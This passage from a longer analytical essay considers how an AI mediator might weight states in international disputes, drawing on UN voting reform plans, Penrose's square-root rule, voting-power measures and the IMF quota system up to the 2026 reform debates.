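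The arithmetic weakens the argument about measurement most. Rival measures of size can differ by a factor of ten or more, which matters a great deal when comparing India with Japan. It hardly matters when comparing India with Tuvalu, because the population ratio is more than ten thousand times as large. The argument from protection is also weaker, because small states could have more weight than their population would give them without having as much as India. The arguments from consent and self-determination are less affected, but they support a right to refuse and a right to run one's own affairs, neither of which depends on how many votes a state has in someone else's dispute.

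### Two plans to weight the votes

Richard Hudson, a journalist who had reported on the UN for 20 years, wanted the Assembly to make binding decisions, and saw that large states would never allow it under the existing rule. His plan, the Binding Triad, would count each vote three times. As Silva (1990), in *Binding Triad, Anyone?*, describes it, a resolution would bind all members if its supporters had

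- at least two thirds of the member states,
- at least two thirds of the population, and
- at least two thirds of the contributions to the UN budget.

Under the plan, the Assembly could not rule on any country's internal affairs, the World Court would settle doubts about what counted as internal, and the UN would have no armed forces of its own. Hudson tested it in three weekend sessions with diplomats from UN missions. Silva, a political sociologist, thought a film about the plan would work well in classrooms, but this was not a prediction that governments would adopt it.

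No single country could block a resolution under the Triad, but some pairs could. India and China now have 34.8% of the world's people, more than a third, so nothing could pass if both opposed it. The United States and China paid 34% of the budget on the 2019 to 2021 scale, so they could also block a resolution together, and China's share has risen since. Because resolutions are so easy to block, the rule mostly preserves the status quo. None of the three drafts in the river example would pass, since none has the support of more than three of the five states.

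Schwartzberg preferred to combine the same three considerations into one number. Each state's share of the votes, its weighted vote or WV, would be

WV = (P + C + M) / 3

where P is its percentage of the population of all UN members, C its percentage of contributions to the budget, and M its percentage of the membership, which is the same for everyone. On his figures from 2003, when the UN had 191 members, the United States would have had (4.672 + 22.000 + 0.524) / 3 = 9.07% of the votes, and the smallest states 0.17% each. That is a ratio of about 52 to 1.

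Schwartzberg's average lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another, so Japan's money compensates for its modest population. Under the Triad it wouldn't, because each count is a separate hurdle. An average also makes blocking harder. On the shares in *The General Assembly*, it would take at least six countries to hold a third of Schwartzberg's votes: China, the United States, India, Japan, Germany and Brazil. He did add a hurdle for binding resolutions, which would need two thirds of the weighted votes and the support of states with more than half of the population. They would also have to fall within an agreed list of subjects, such as the high seas or the arms trade.

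*The General Assembly* recommends replacing each country's contributions in the formula with its share of the world economy. This would raise India's share of the votes to 7.9% and China's to 12%. The chapter acknowledges that a government could gain votes by letting its population grow faster than the world average, and that it may be unjust to give the rich a bigger voice because they have more money. It also expresses doubts about M, which it argues is easiest to defend as a way of getting small states to accept the change.

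Neither Schwartzberg nor the chapter really explains why each term should count for a third. Giving M half the weight and the other two terms a quarter each would raise Lesotho's share from 0.18% to about 0.27% and lower China's from 10.3% to 7.9%. The formula looks objective because anyone can check the data, but its weights are a choice that an AI mediator would have to defend if it adopted the formula.

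### Why the rule has lasted

Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. By Schwartzberg's count, 33 states would have gained voting strength from his formula and 158 would have lost some. Ratification took 128 states at the time, so at least 95 governments would have had to approve a cut in their own share. He argued that the losing states would be better off together holding 38% of the votes in an Assembly with real powers than 83% in one without any. The bargain is reasonable in principle, but these states would lose voting strength immediately and would have to trust that the Assembly would gain those powers later.

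The permanent members have less to gain than the formula suggests. Most of them would get more votes in the Assembly, but the Assembly, which they can now ignore, would be able to bind them. Schwartzberg also wanted to abolish the veto, either at once or over about fifteen years, though he thought the Assembly could change its voting even if the Council stayed as it was.

Members have amended the UN Charter only to enlarge two of its councils and adjust related numbers, and the last amendment came into force in 1973. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2006), a magazine for American diplomats, called for serious consideration of weighted voting and repeated an old joke describing the Assembly as "one nation, one vote and no power". The Assembly's voting system has not changed since then.

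The main reform effort in 2026 relies on Article 109, which provides for a general conference to review the Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, and no veto applies to that step. A campaign called the Article 109 Coalition is named after the provision. Peace Magazine's *Article 109 Coalition* (July 2026) treats the veto as central to the UN's paralysis and doesn't single out the Assembly's voting rule. Even if a conference met, all five permanent members would still have to ratify its proposals. Each state would also have one vote at the conference, so a plan to end equal voting would first have to pass under that rule.

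### What a mediator could learn from consensus

The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the text passes. Delegations that dislike a paragraph can say so for the record without blocking the rest. Even the budget, an important question that formally needs a two-thirds majority, passes by consensus, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *International Organizations*. This suits both the large contributors, who have few votes but pay most of the bill, and the small ones, who could outvote them but couldn't make them pay.

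An AI mediator could copy much of this procedure. It could send every delegation the same draft and ask which sentences it could not accept. It could then rewrite those sentences, show everyone what had changed and why, and let a state attach a reservation where no wording satisfied it. A small country may have three diplomats covering dozens of negotiations, and a busy human chair tends to spend more time with the delegations that can block the deal. An AI would have an advantage here, because it can read Tuvalu's submission as closely as India's and answer both overnight.

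Consensus has its own biases, and an AI that used it would inherit them. Silence from a three-person mission may mean that nobody had time to read the draft, so the AI should ask for an answer and not treat silence as agreement. Letting any state object also favours those that prefer the status quo. A state that already takes most of a river's water can keep it by objecting to every draft. In the Assembly, a delegation that holds out knows that the others can outvote it. A mediator cannot call a vote, so the state that would do best without an agreement can hold out longest, and the results are unequal even though every state has the same right to object.

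### Equal votes and fair terms

An AI could accept every argument for giving each state one vote without concluding that it should give states equal weight when it judges whether a draft is fair. States can have an equal say in a decision that treats them very unequally, and UN members seem to accept this. Under Article 17 of the Charter, the General Assembly divides the UN's expenses among them, and for 2019 to 2021 it charged the United States 22% and Lesotho 0.001%. The two countries have equal votes in the Assembly, yet it decided that one should pay 22,000 times as much as the other, and hardly anyone regards this as an insult to Lesotho's sovereignty.

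The arguments for equal votes are also much weaker when a mediator judges terms instead of counting votes. Voting rules have to work for every future question, including unforeseen ones, and between governments that don't trust one another, which is a reason to prefer a crude rule that no one can manipulate. A mediator needs such a rule less because it is judging one particular draft and can check much of what the draft would do. The worry about domination still applies, since an AI that favoured large states would add to the advantages they already have. But this is a reason to look out for weak parties, and a weak party may be a poor province of a large state rather than a small state.

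Suppose a scheme would save the homes of all 9,362 people in Tuvalu but leave each of India's 1.48 billion people worse off. If the AI scores each country by how its average inhabitant fares and gives the two scores equal weight, it will recommend the scheme even if each Indian loses nearly as much as each Tuvaluan gains. Almost nobody would call that fair to India's population. If the AI adds up individual gains and losses instead, it will reject the scheme once each Indian loses more than 1/157,700 of what each Tuvaluan gains. Many people would find that too harsh, because Tuvalu would also lose its territory and perhaps its existence as a country. This may justify some extra weight for a state whose survival is at stake, but it doesn't justify equal weight when the same two countries are arguing over fishing fees.

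Equality makes more sense as a rule for how the mediator treats the delegations. The mediator can give each delegation the same access to drafts, the same effort in answering objections and the same freedom to leave the talks, while still judging the terms by their effects on people. Article 31 of the UN Charter makes a similar distinction between speaking and voting. It lets a UN member without a seat on the Security Council join a discussion there, without voting, when the Council considers that member's interests "specially affected".

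## How much should population count?

If equal votes give too little weight to the difference in population between India and Tuvalu, the obvious alternative is to give each state votes in proportion to its population. India would then have about 157,700 votes for each one of Tuvalu's. In 1946, the British statistician Lionel Penrose argued that this would give large countries too much influence. He proposed the square-root rule, under which a country with four times as many people has twice the influence. Whether he was right depends mostly on how much people in the same country agree with one another.

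### How most states can outvote most people

Suppose three states have ten people each. In two of them, six people favour a draft and four oppose it. In the third, all ten oppose it. If each government follows its majority, the draft passes by two states to one, although only 12 of the 30 people want it. This can happen in any two-tier voting system, in which people choose representatives who then vote on behalf of their whole state. In the American presidential election of 2000, Al Gore won more votes than George W. Bush but lost in the Electoral College, where most states cast all their votes for one candidate.

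Weighting by population doesn't help here, because the three states are the same size. Kirsch and Langner (2018) point out in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* that no weights can guarantee that the governments' decision matches the popular vote. This is because a government can't split its vote. The first state's "yes" counts for ten people, although six agree and four disagree. Its net support is the margin, 6 − 4 = 2. If the three governments had 2, 2 and 10 votes, matching their margins on this draft, the draft would fail, as it should.

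Large states can have small margins too, and votes weighted by population then exaggerate support within them. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, imagine a union of 100 million people. One state has 49 million, three have 16 million each and three have 1 million each. A proposal has the support of 25 million people in the largest state, two thirds of the people in each of the smallest states and a quarter in each of the middle three. Only 39% of the union supports it, but the largest state and the three smallest vote in favour. That gives it 52 of 100 votes by population and four of seven states, so it would pass even under a rule that required both majorities. With votes by square root (7, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1), it gets 10 of 22 and fails. Życzkowski and Słomczyński picked these numbers to make the point, and other numbers would count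 against the square root, so the case for it has to rest on what happens on average.

### Where the square root comes from

Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same chance of changing the outcome. A citizen's vote changes the result in their own country only if everyone else divides evenly. Suppose that the number of voters, n, is odd, and that each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. With three voters, the other two divide evenly in 2 of the 4 ways they can vote, so the chance is 1/2. With five voters it is 6 in 16, or 3/8. In general, if there are 2j others, the chance is

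(2j)! / (j! × j! × 2^(2j))

where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j. For large numbers, a standard approximation for factorials reduces this to 1/√(πj). Since j is about half of n, the chance is roughly

√(2/(πn))

A voter's chance of being decisive is about 1 in 1,250 in a country of 1 million voters and about 1 in 7,500 in a country of 36 million. The larger country has 36 times as many voters, but each is only six times less likely to be decisive.

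A citizen changes the final decision only if they change their country's vote and that vote changes the result among the countries, so their overall chance is the product of the two probabilities. The first probability falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the country's population, so citizens everywhere have the same overall chance if the second rises in proportion to √n. On this argument, India should have about 397 times Tuvalu's influence.

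Another of Życzkowski and Słomczyński's examples shows why votes proportional to population favour large countries. One state has 80 million people and eight have 10 million each, and opinion is close to evenly divided everywhere. The eight small states will usually split, perhaps four against four or five against three, so the large state decides almost every time. A bare majority within it, just over 40 million people, then decides for all 160 million. If votes are proportional to the square root of population, the large state has about 2.8 times as many votes as each small one, and it loses if at least six of the eight oppose it.

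### Votes and voting power

Penrose's argument is about voting power, the probability that a voter's choice changes the result. A country's voting power can differ a lot from its share of the votes. If three countries have 3, 2 and 2 votes and a proposal needs more than half, any two can pass it, so the country with 3 votes has no more power than the others.

The usual measure is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who introduced it in 1965 without knowing Penrose's work. A country's Banzhaf power is the share of all possible combinations of the other countries' votes in which its own vote decides the outcome, with every combination treated as equally likely. Dividing each country's figure by the total for all countries gives shares that add up to 100%.

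Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, give an example with four countries, where a proposal again needs more than half of the votes:

| Country | Share of people | Power if votes match population | Adjusted votes | Power with adjusted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 50% | 40 | 41.7% |
| B | 25% | 16.7% | 25 | 25% |
| C | 24% | 16.7% | 25 | 25% |
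| D | 9% | 16.7% | 10 | 8.3% |

When votes match population, A can pass a proposal with any one partner, and the other three can pass one together. B, C and D are therefore interchangeable, although B has almost three times as many people as D. The other three countries can vote in eight ways, and A's vote decides in six of them. B, C and D each decide in two of eight. After the adjustment, A and D have exactly half of the votes between them, which isn't enough, and D's vote matters only when B and C are in favour and A is against. Taking two votes from A and adding one each to C and D brings everyone's power close to their share of the people. (Kurz and colleagues use a related measure, the Shapley value, which here gives the same figures.)

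An AI that gave states votes by the square root of their population would therefore not automatically give them power by the square root. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found that it comes very close if the threshold, the share of votes a proposal needs to pass, is right. For a union of M states they put the best threshold at about

1/2 + 1/√(πM)

The best threshold averages 60.9% for a union of 27 states and 54.1% for one of 193. These averages cover all the ways a union's people could be spread among its states, so actual populations give slightly different answers. For the 27 countries that belonged to the European Union in 2010, the best threshold was 61.6%.

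This threshold makes change difficult. If every state voted by tossing a coin, only about 16% of proposals would pass in a large union, because the threshold is one standard deviation above the average share of votes a proposal would get.

### Votes that do the most good

A mediator could aim for the greatest total benefit, added up over everyone in the union, instead of equal influence. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) proved that if opinions in different countries are independent, the best weight for a country under this aim is the surplus of support its vote can be expected to represent. If 62% of a country's people typically agree with its government's vote and 38% disagree, the surplus is 24% of the population. The expected surplus is the margin from the three-state example, averaged over the proposals that might come up.

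Their smallest case has two countries with one person each and one country with three, and everyone decides independently. The three people all agree a quarter of the time, for a margin of 3, and otherwise split two to one, for a margin of 1. Their average margin is 1.5, so the best voting weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which let any two countries outvote the third. Weighting votes by population would let the country of three decide everything alone, and the outcome would more often go against the majority of the five people.

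If the third country has seven people, its average margin is about 2.2, which is more than the other two have together. It now decides everything alone, and the people in the small countries have no influence. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that maximising the total can treat people in different countries very unequally. When countries are large and their voters are independent, aiming for equal influence and aiming for the greatest benefit both lead to square-root votes, but this agreement is partly a coincidence.

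Barberà and Jackson model people who aren't independent by dividing each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members, whose members all want the same thing. If every block has 1 million people, Germany has 83 blocks and France 59, and their best weights are 7.3 and 6.2, roughly proportional to the square roots of their populations. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, so that Germany's are bigger, the best weights are proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson expect real countries to fall between these cases, since small countries such as Luxembourg surely have more than one block but fewer than the largest countries do.

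Two further results matter for mediation. The best weight depends on whether a government's vote reflects what its people want, so a large country under a dictator who ignores public opinion should have less weight than a smaller one whose government follows it. The threshold for passing a proposal depends on how the harm from a bad change compares with the benefit of a good one. If people who prefer the status quo care twice as much as those who prefer change, a proposal should need two thirds of the weighted votes, and if they care three times as much, it should need three quarters. A mediator can debate these ratios with the parties more easily than a formula containing π.

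### When compatriots agree

Critics rightly object that the square-root rule assumes voters decide independently and are each as likely to vote yes as no. If that were true, the average margin in a country of 36 million voters would be about 4,800 votes. Real national votes are hardly ever that close.

Kirsch and Langner replace the coins with a shared national leaning, which could come from a country's traditions or its opinion leaders and which changes from one proposal to the next. If this leaning makes each person 51% likely to vote one way instead of 50%, the average margin rises to about 720,000 in the country of 36 million and about 20,000 in a country of 1 million. The ratio of the margins is now 36 to 1, the same as the ratio of the populations. Any shared leaning has this effect if the countries are large enough, because the leaning's contribution to the margin grows in proportion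 to population, while the contribution of chance grows only with its square root.

Agreement can also arise because people copy one another. Kirsch and Langner study this with a version of the model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Below a critical strength of mutual influence, the best weights still follow the square root of population. Above it, they are proportional to population. The best weights therefore depend on why compatriots agree as well as how much they agree. Kirsch and Langner also consider a leaning that people in all countries share. The distribution of votes then hardly matters, because the governments nearly always vote the same way.

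Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions on an amount, such as the size of a subsidy. They assume that each person has an ideal amount, each government adopts the median of its citizens' ideals, and the council settles on the median of the governments' positions, weighted by votes. In a country of n people, each citizen has a 1/n chance of being the median, so citizens of different countries have equal influence only if a country's chance of deciding the outcome is proportional to n. If opinions are independent, large countries already have an advantage, because their medians vary less by chance and so are more often near the centre, where the council's decision falls. With equal votes, a country four times as large decides the outcome about twice as often, so it needs only about twice the votes (the square root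 of four) to decide it four times as often.

A shared national leaning removes this advantage, because it moves the positions of large and small countries equally. Even a very small leaning is enough. Kurz and colleagues' formula assumes many countries and decisions by simple majority. If the standard deviation of national leanings is only 1% of that of individual opinions, the formula implies that a country of 36 million should have almost 36 times as many votes as a country of 1 million. At 0.1%, the ratio should still be about 23 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 under the square-root rule. In their simulations with the populations of the 27 EU members, the best rule also moved quickly from the square root towards proportionality.

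This weakens the case for the square root, because people in one country share a language, a tax system, newspapers and often a coastline, and they are bound to agree more with each other than with foreigners on many questions. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that the assumption of independence is false, but they defend using it because, they argue, the patterns of agreement differ from case to case and change over time, and nobody has a rival model that captures them properly. They also cite an argument by Kirsch that agreement among compatriots tends to weaken over time, so a voting system meant to last for decades should ignore it.

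This reply also has a moral version. People choosing a constitution might do so behind a "veil of ignorance", as though they didn't know which country they would belong to or what its people would want. Kurz and colleagues take the idea seriously but note that it leaves open which differences between nations the designers should still take into account. They add that if voters really were interchangeable, nobody should mind redrawing the borders to make all constituencies equal in size, which would remove the problem. But nations keep their borders largely because their people are not interchangeable.

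The defence works fairly well for a constitution but badly for a mediator, which handles one dispute and can find out whether the people on each side want the same thing. The claim that agreement is weakening doesn't help the defence much either, since even slight agreement makes proportional votes better.

### What a wrong guess would cost

An AI could easily misjudge how much compatriots agree, so it matters how much a mistake would worsen the results. Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, shows how to compare imperfect weights. If compatriots share a leaning and there are many countries, the better of two sets of weights is the one closer to proportional to population, as measured by the angle between the list of weights and the list of populations. If opinions are independent, the better set is the one closer to proportional to the square roots of the populations.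 Kikuchi also gives a formula for the probability that the decision goes against the majority of people, as it did with the three states of ten.

The table applies this formula to a large union with the same number of states at each of the five sizes in the river example. In the middle column, each country's margin is equally likely to fall anywhere from a unanimous no to a unanimous yes.

| Votes | Majority loses if compatriots share a leaning | Majority loses if all opinions are independent |
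|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28% | 25% |
| By square root of population | 19% | 21% |
| By population | 17% | 22% |

Equal votes do worst in both columns. Choosing the wrong one of the other two rules makes a surprisingly small difference of about two percentage points. Square-root votes are therefore a decent compromise for an AI with no information about opinion inside the countries, even if Penrose's argument for them is weak. The differences would probably be larger among UN members, whose populations vary far more than those of the countries compared here.

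All the percentages are high, even under the best possible weights. Most of the error comes from letting each government cast an undivided vote.

### What an AI would have to find out

To do better than a compromise, an AI would have to estimate how alike the interests of a country's people are on the issue, which can change the weights enormously. Suppose India and Tuvalu disagree about a plan to slow sea-level rise, which threatens every home in Tuvalu. All 9,362 Tuvaluans want the same thing, so Tuvalu's margin is 9,362. If each Indian is equally likely to take either side, independently of the others, India's expected margin is only about 30,700, and its weight should be about three times Tuvalu's. If Indians are unanimous too, the ratio returns to 157,700 to 1. On a question where Indians are unanimous and Tuvaluans are independent, it rises to about 19 million to 1.

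The coin-tossing cases are extreme, but they show why no single set of weights can be right for every subject. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* suggests that a union could use different rules for different policies. Square-root votes might be fair on competition law, where every country may have a similar range of opinion, while proportional votes might be fairer on fisheries or farming, where some countries are islands and others have no coast. An AI mediator could even set weights for each clause of a draft, though delegations would then argue about the weights as well as the clauses.

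Statisticians have begun to work out how to make such estimates. In *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025) use the magnet model to infer from past votes how strongly people in a group influence one another, and from that derive the group's best weight. They mention AI-based decision systems among the possible uses. The method requires only the average of the squared margins in a series of votes. If a country had 1 million voters who decided independently, the square root of that average would be about 1,000 votes, so margins regularly in the tens of thousands are a clear sign of agreement.

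The exact calculation is impractical for large populations because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of voters. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth, 2025) offers an approximation that requires the same amount of computation for any population size. It can't determine the strength of influence when that strength is close to the critical value. This limitation matters because the critical value is where the best weights switch from the square root of population to being proportional to population.

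Finding the data would be harder than doing the calculations. Both methods need repeated votes that follow the same pattern, and no country has held a long series of referendums on a question such as how to share a river. Both also assume that people in different countries decide independently, which is doubtful for allies and neighbours. An AI could use opinion polls instead, but a poll of 1,000 people can't reliably tell a 51% leaning from an even split, and Kirsch and Langner's model shows that the weight given to population depends heavily on that difference.

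Governments would also learn that any rule based on expected margins gives a state more weight when it appears to speak for a united people. A government that controls the press could create that appearance by silencing its critics, while a democracy would lose weight for allowing a vocal opposition.

Good surveys would make much of this unnecessary. Życzkowski and Słomczyński use probability because nobody knows how many people in each country support a given proposal. If an AI could ask a reliable sample of people in every country about the draft, it could scale each country's answers to its population and add them together, without giving governments votes that need weighting.

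## Should economic weight count, as it does at the IMF?

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, a member's share of the votes depends mainly on the size of its economy. India has 2.6% of the votes, while Japan, with less than a tenth of India's population, has 6.1%. An AI mediator that gave more weight to larger economies could point out that 191 states accepted this principle when they joined the IMF.

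### How members get their votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which is its financial stake in the organisation. The quota determines how much the member pays in, how much it can normally borrow, its share of any new reserves the IMF issues, and most of its votes. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDR of its quota. (The SDR, or special drawing right, is the IMF's unit of account, and its value is based on a basket of five major currencies.) Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502% of all votes.

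The members have about 5.04 million votes between them, so there are about 277,300 basic votes, or 1,452 for each member. The United States has a quota of about 82,994 million SDR and Tuvalu has one of 2.5 million, which gives them these totals, as listed by Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*:

- United States: 829,942 + 1,452 = 831,394 votes, or 16.49%
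- Tuvalu: 25 + 1,452 = 1,477 votes, or 0.03%

The American quota is about 33,200 times as large as Tuvalu's, but basic votes reduce the ratio of votes to 563 to 1. According to *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), basic votes made up 11.3% of the total when the IMF began, more than they do now. Their share peaked at about 16% in the late 1950s, as new countries joined, and then fell to 2% before a reform agreed in 2008 raised it to the present level.

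### The 2008 formula

The same reform introduced the current formula for quotas:

CQS = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

CQS stands for calculated quota share. Each variable is the country's share of the world total:

- GDP, or gross domestic product, is the country's output, averaged over three years. Output at market exchange rates counts for 60% of this figure. The other 40% is output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries.
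- Openness is the sum of the country's current payments to and from the rest of the world, averaged over five years.
- Variability is how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate around their trend over 13 years.
- Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, averaged over 12 months.

The exponent of 0.95 slightly narrows the gaps between countries. If one country's weighted total is 100 times another's, its calculated share is only about 79 times as large. The IMF then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

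The IMF's quota formula gives a larger share both to countries with large reserves, which can afford to lend, and to countries with volatile receipts, which are more likely to need a loan. This makes some sense for a quota that governs contributions and borrowing as well as votes, but it is hard to see why volatile receipts should entitle a country to a bigger say.

The formula only guides the negotiations in which members set their actual quotas. In the figures Colodenco and colleagues use, the United States has a calculated share of 14.8% and an actual share of 17.4%, while China's are 14.6% and 6.4%. One reason for such gaps is that about 70% of past quota increases went to members in proportion to their existing quotas, which leaves shares unchanged. Colodenco and colleagues also report that the founders designed the original 1944 formula to fit shares the major economies had already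 agreed.

### Blocking with 16.5%

The Board of Governors, which the IMF describes as its highest decision-making body, has one governor from each member, usually the finance minister or the head of the central bank. Most of its decisions need half of the votes, but some of the most important, including any change to quotas, need 85%. The 190 members other than the United States have 83.51% of the votes combined, so the United States can block any of these decisions alone.

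Other countries can block these decisions by acting together. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have just over 16% of the votes. The five original members of BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have 14.1%, slightly too little to block a decision. With Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined later, the group has almost 17%. The Brazilian economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, quoted by Colodenco and colleagues, wrote that "veto power is used to protect veto power". No country can take votes from the United States without its consent.

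Petróczy calculated each member's Banzhaf power, which measures how often its vote would decide the outcome, at every threshold from 50% to 87%. The table shows some of the results.

| Member | Power at 50% | Power at 85% | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.91% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.91% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.91% | 6.08% |
| India | 2.43% | 2.73% | 2.63% |
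| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.59% | 2.22% |

In decisions by simple majority, the United States has considerably more power than its share of the votes, and the other large members have a little less than theirs. When a proposal needs 85% of the votes, few combinations of members can pass it, and most of those that barely can would fail if they lost any large member. Japan's vote then decides the outcome about as often as the American one. This doesn't show that the 85% threshold makes the United States weak, because the index assumes that members vote at random and measures only how often each member's vote is decisive relative to the others, when at 85% any member's vote rarely is. The United States is still the only country that can block a proposal alone, which matters more when the existing rules already suit it.

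Petróczy found that a threshold of 58% would bring power closest to votes overall, with the United States at 16.94%. Measured by the member with the largest relative gap between power and votes, the best threshold is 60%. At 58%, about 26% of all possible combinations of votes would pass a proposal, compared with about half under a simple majority. Petróczy concludes that members should negotiate the threshold as well as the votes. If an AI mediator puts forward only drafts with enough weighted support, states should likewise negotiate its cut-off, because the cut-off can change a state's influence as much as the weights do.

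### Those who pay and those who borrow

The main argument for weighting votes by contribution is that countries won't fund an institution they can't control. Petróczy cites a 2007 paper by Blomberg and Broz that models the IMF as a kind of insurance, in which rich countries pay to support poor ones. In their model, rich countries will provide more money if it gives them more control over how the IMF uses it. If three creditors put in 90% of a fund's money but seven borrowers had most of the votes, the borrowers could vote for lower interest and easier conditions. The creditors would expect this and put in less, so the borrowers might end up worse off than if they had accepted fewer votes. The same reasoning could apply to a joint AI project in which states get votes for what they invest.

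This is a good reason to give contributors influence over a shared fund, but it doesn't justify giving rich countries more weight in general. The two are easy to confuse at the IMF because a member's contribution depends largely on the size of its economy. The argument doesn't support the present shares very well either. A member can't choose to pay more in order to vote more, since every change in quotas needs 85% of the votes. Under the IMF's own formula, China's quota share would more than double, so it would contribute more and have more votes.

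Critics of economic weighting object that borrowers live with the consequences of IMF decisions. When the IMF lends to a government in trouble, it usually attaches conditions on spending, taxes and other policies, and the people who lose a subsidy or a public job live in the borrowing country. Colodenco and colleagues note that the countries most likely to need IMF loans, and with the fewest other sources of money, have small quotas and little influence. These countries may have to cut services such as hospitals, while creditors risk only part of their money. If weight should depend on what a party has at stake, borrowers have a strong claim to more of it, though perhaps not to a majority of the votes on how to use money that others have provided.

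Votes at the IMF also still reflect past wealth. Advanced economies have about 15% of the world's people and 60% of the votes. Japan has slightly more votes than China, although it produces 3.5% of world output and China more than 18%, according to the Boston University figures. Most quota increases have preserved existing shares, so a country that was rich when members last redistributed quotas keeps its votes after other economies have overtaken it.

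### Sixty per cent of output and forty per cent of votes

Reformers most often point out that emerging and developing economies account for about 60% of world output but have only 40% of IMF votes. Colodenco and colleagues measure that output at purchasing power parity. At market exchange rates, the share is nearer 40%, so most of the gap disappears for the group as a whole, though China has too few votes for its output on either measure.

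The right measure of output depends on whether votes should reflect what a country produces or what it can contribute. Colodenco and colleagues prefer to give purchasing power parity more weight, because market rates undervalue services that don't cross borders, such as haircuts, and can swing sharply in a crisis even when a country's real output is stable. For 142 of the 190 members they studied, output is larger at purchasing power parity than at market rates. But a country has to lend abroad in currency that others will accept, and market rates better indicate how much of it the country can provide.

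Applying the current formula in full would not help most developing countries. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that China's share of the votes would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%, while the American share would fall to 13.99%, below the level needed for a veto. As a group, developing countries other than China would lose a quarter of a percentage point of quota share. The poorest quarter of members would see their share of quotas fall from 3.44% to 2.85%, and sub-Saharan Africa's would fall from 3.53% to 2.72%. Luxembourg would gain more than Indonesia, probably because so much money passes through its banks and funds. Colodenco and colleagues argue that the formula's openness measure counts cross-border flows twice and so favours advanced economies.

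The report's preferred replacement drops openness and reserves. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, give it as

CQS = (0.85 × GDP + 0.15 × variability)^0.903

with 55% of the GDP figure at market rates and 45% at purchasing power parity. Developing countries other than China would go from 32% of quotas to 36.2%. The formula would also keep the American veto and stop China from getting one, and it does so by design, because Colodenco and colleagues considered only formulas that met both conditions. This is realistic, since the United States could block anything else. It also means that they chose the coefficients partly for the results, much as the founders did in 1944.

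### Who would lose from more basic votes

Another reform would raise the share of basic votes to about 11%, as it was at the IMF's founding, or to 14.3%. According to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, 14.3% is the highest share that would preserve the American veto. The table applies both figures to members' current quotas.

| Member | Votes now | Basic votes at 11% | Basic votes at 14.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
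| United States | 16.49% | 15.56% | 15.01% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.75% | 5.56% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.51% | 2.43% |
| Bangladesh | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Tuvalu | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.08% |

A member would lose votes if its quota is above the average of 0.52% of the total. Of the 191 members, 34 would lose votes and 157 would gain them. Most of the big losers are rich, but the 34 also include Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. China would lose votes even though it already has far fewer than its economy would justify, so the Boston University researchers recommend combining the change with a separate quota increase for China.

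Basic votes have the same weakness as equal votes in the General Assembly. Under the 14.3% plan, Tuvalu's share would more than double, while populous Bangladesh's would rise by about a tenth. The change would help small states, many of which are poor, much more than it would help poor people in large states.

### The dispute since 2023

The IMF must review quotas at least every five years. The 16th review ended in December 2023 with an agreement to raise every quota by 50%. Since basic votes are a fixed percentage of the total, they would grow at the same rate, and no member's share of the votes would change. The increase had still not taken effect by October 2026, because members had not completed the domestic approvals it required. At a meeting in Bangkok that month, finance ministers and central bankers again called on members to complete these approvals, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.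 China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked there for quick agreement on a new formula, with a timetable and a roadmap.

Redistribution was left to the 17th review, due to end in 2028. Members had told the IMF's Executive Board to develop options, including a new formula, by June 2025. In October 2025, the G-24 (2025), a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on the IMF and the World Bank, noted that the Board had missed this deadline. By then members had settled for a smaller first step, which was to agree on general principles by April 2026.

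The IMF (2026) published the eight Diriyah Guiding Principles, and the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), which advises the IMF's governors, endorsed them in April. Under the fifth principle, formulas should continue to guide quota shares, along with "other considerations deemed relevant by the membership". Shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the poorest members and avoid excessive change in any single review. The preamble records that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards and that they will work on a new one, but it gives no variables or coefficients. The condition about excessive change also makes it unlikely that China will gain in one step the 8.2 percentage points between its current quota share and the share the present formula would give it.

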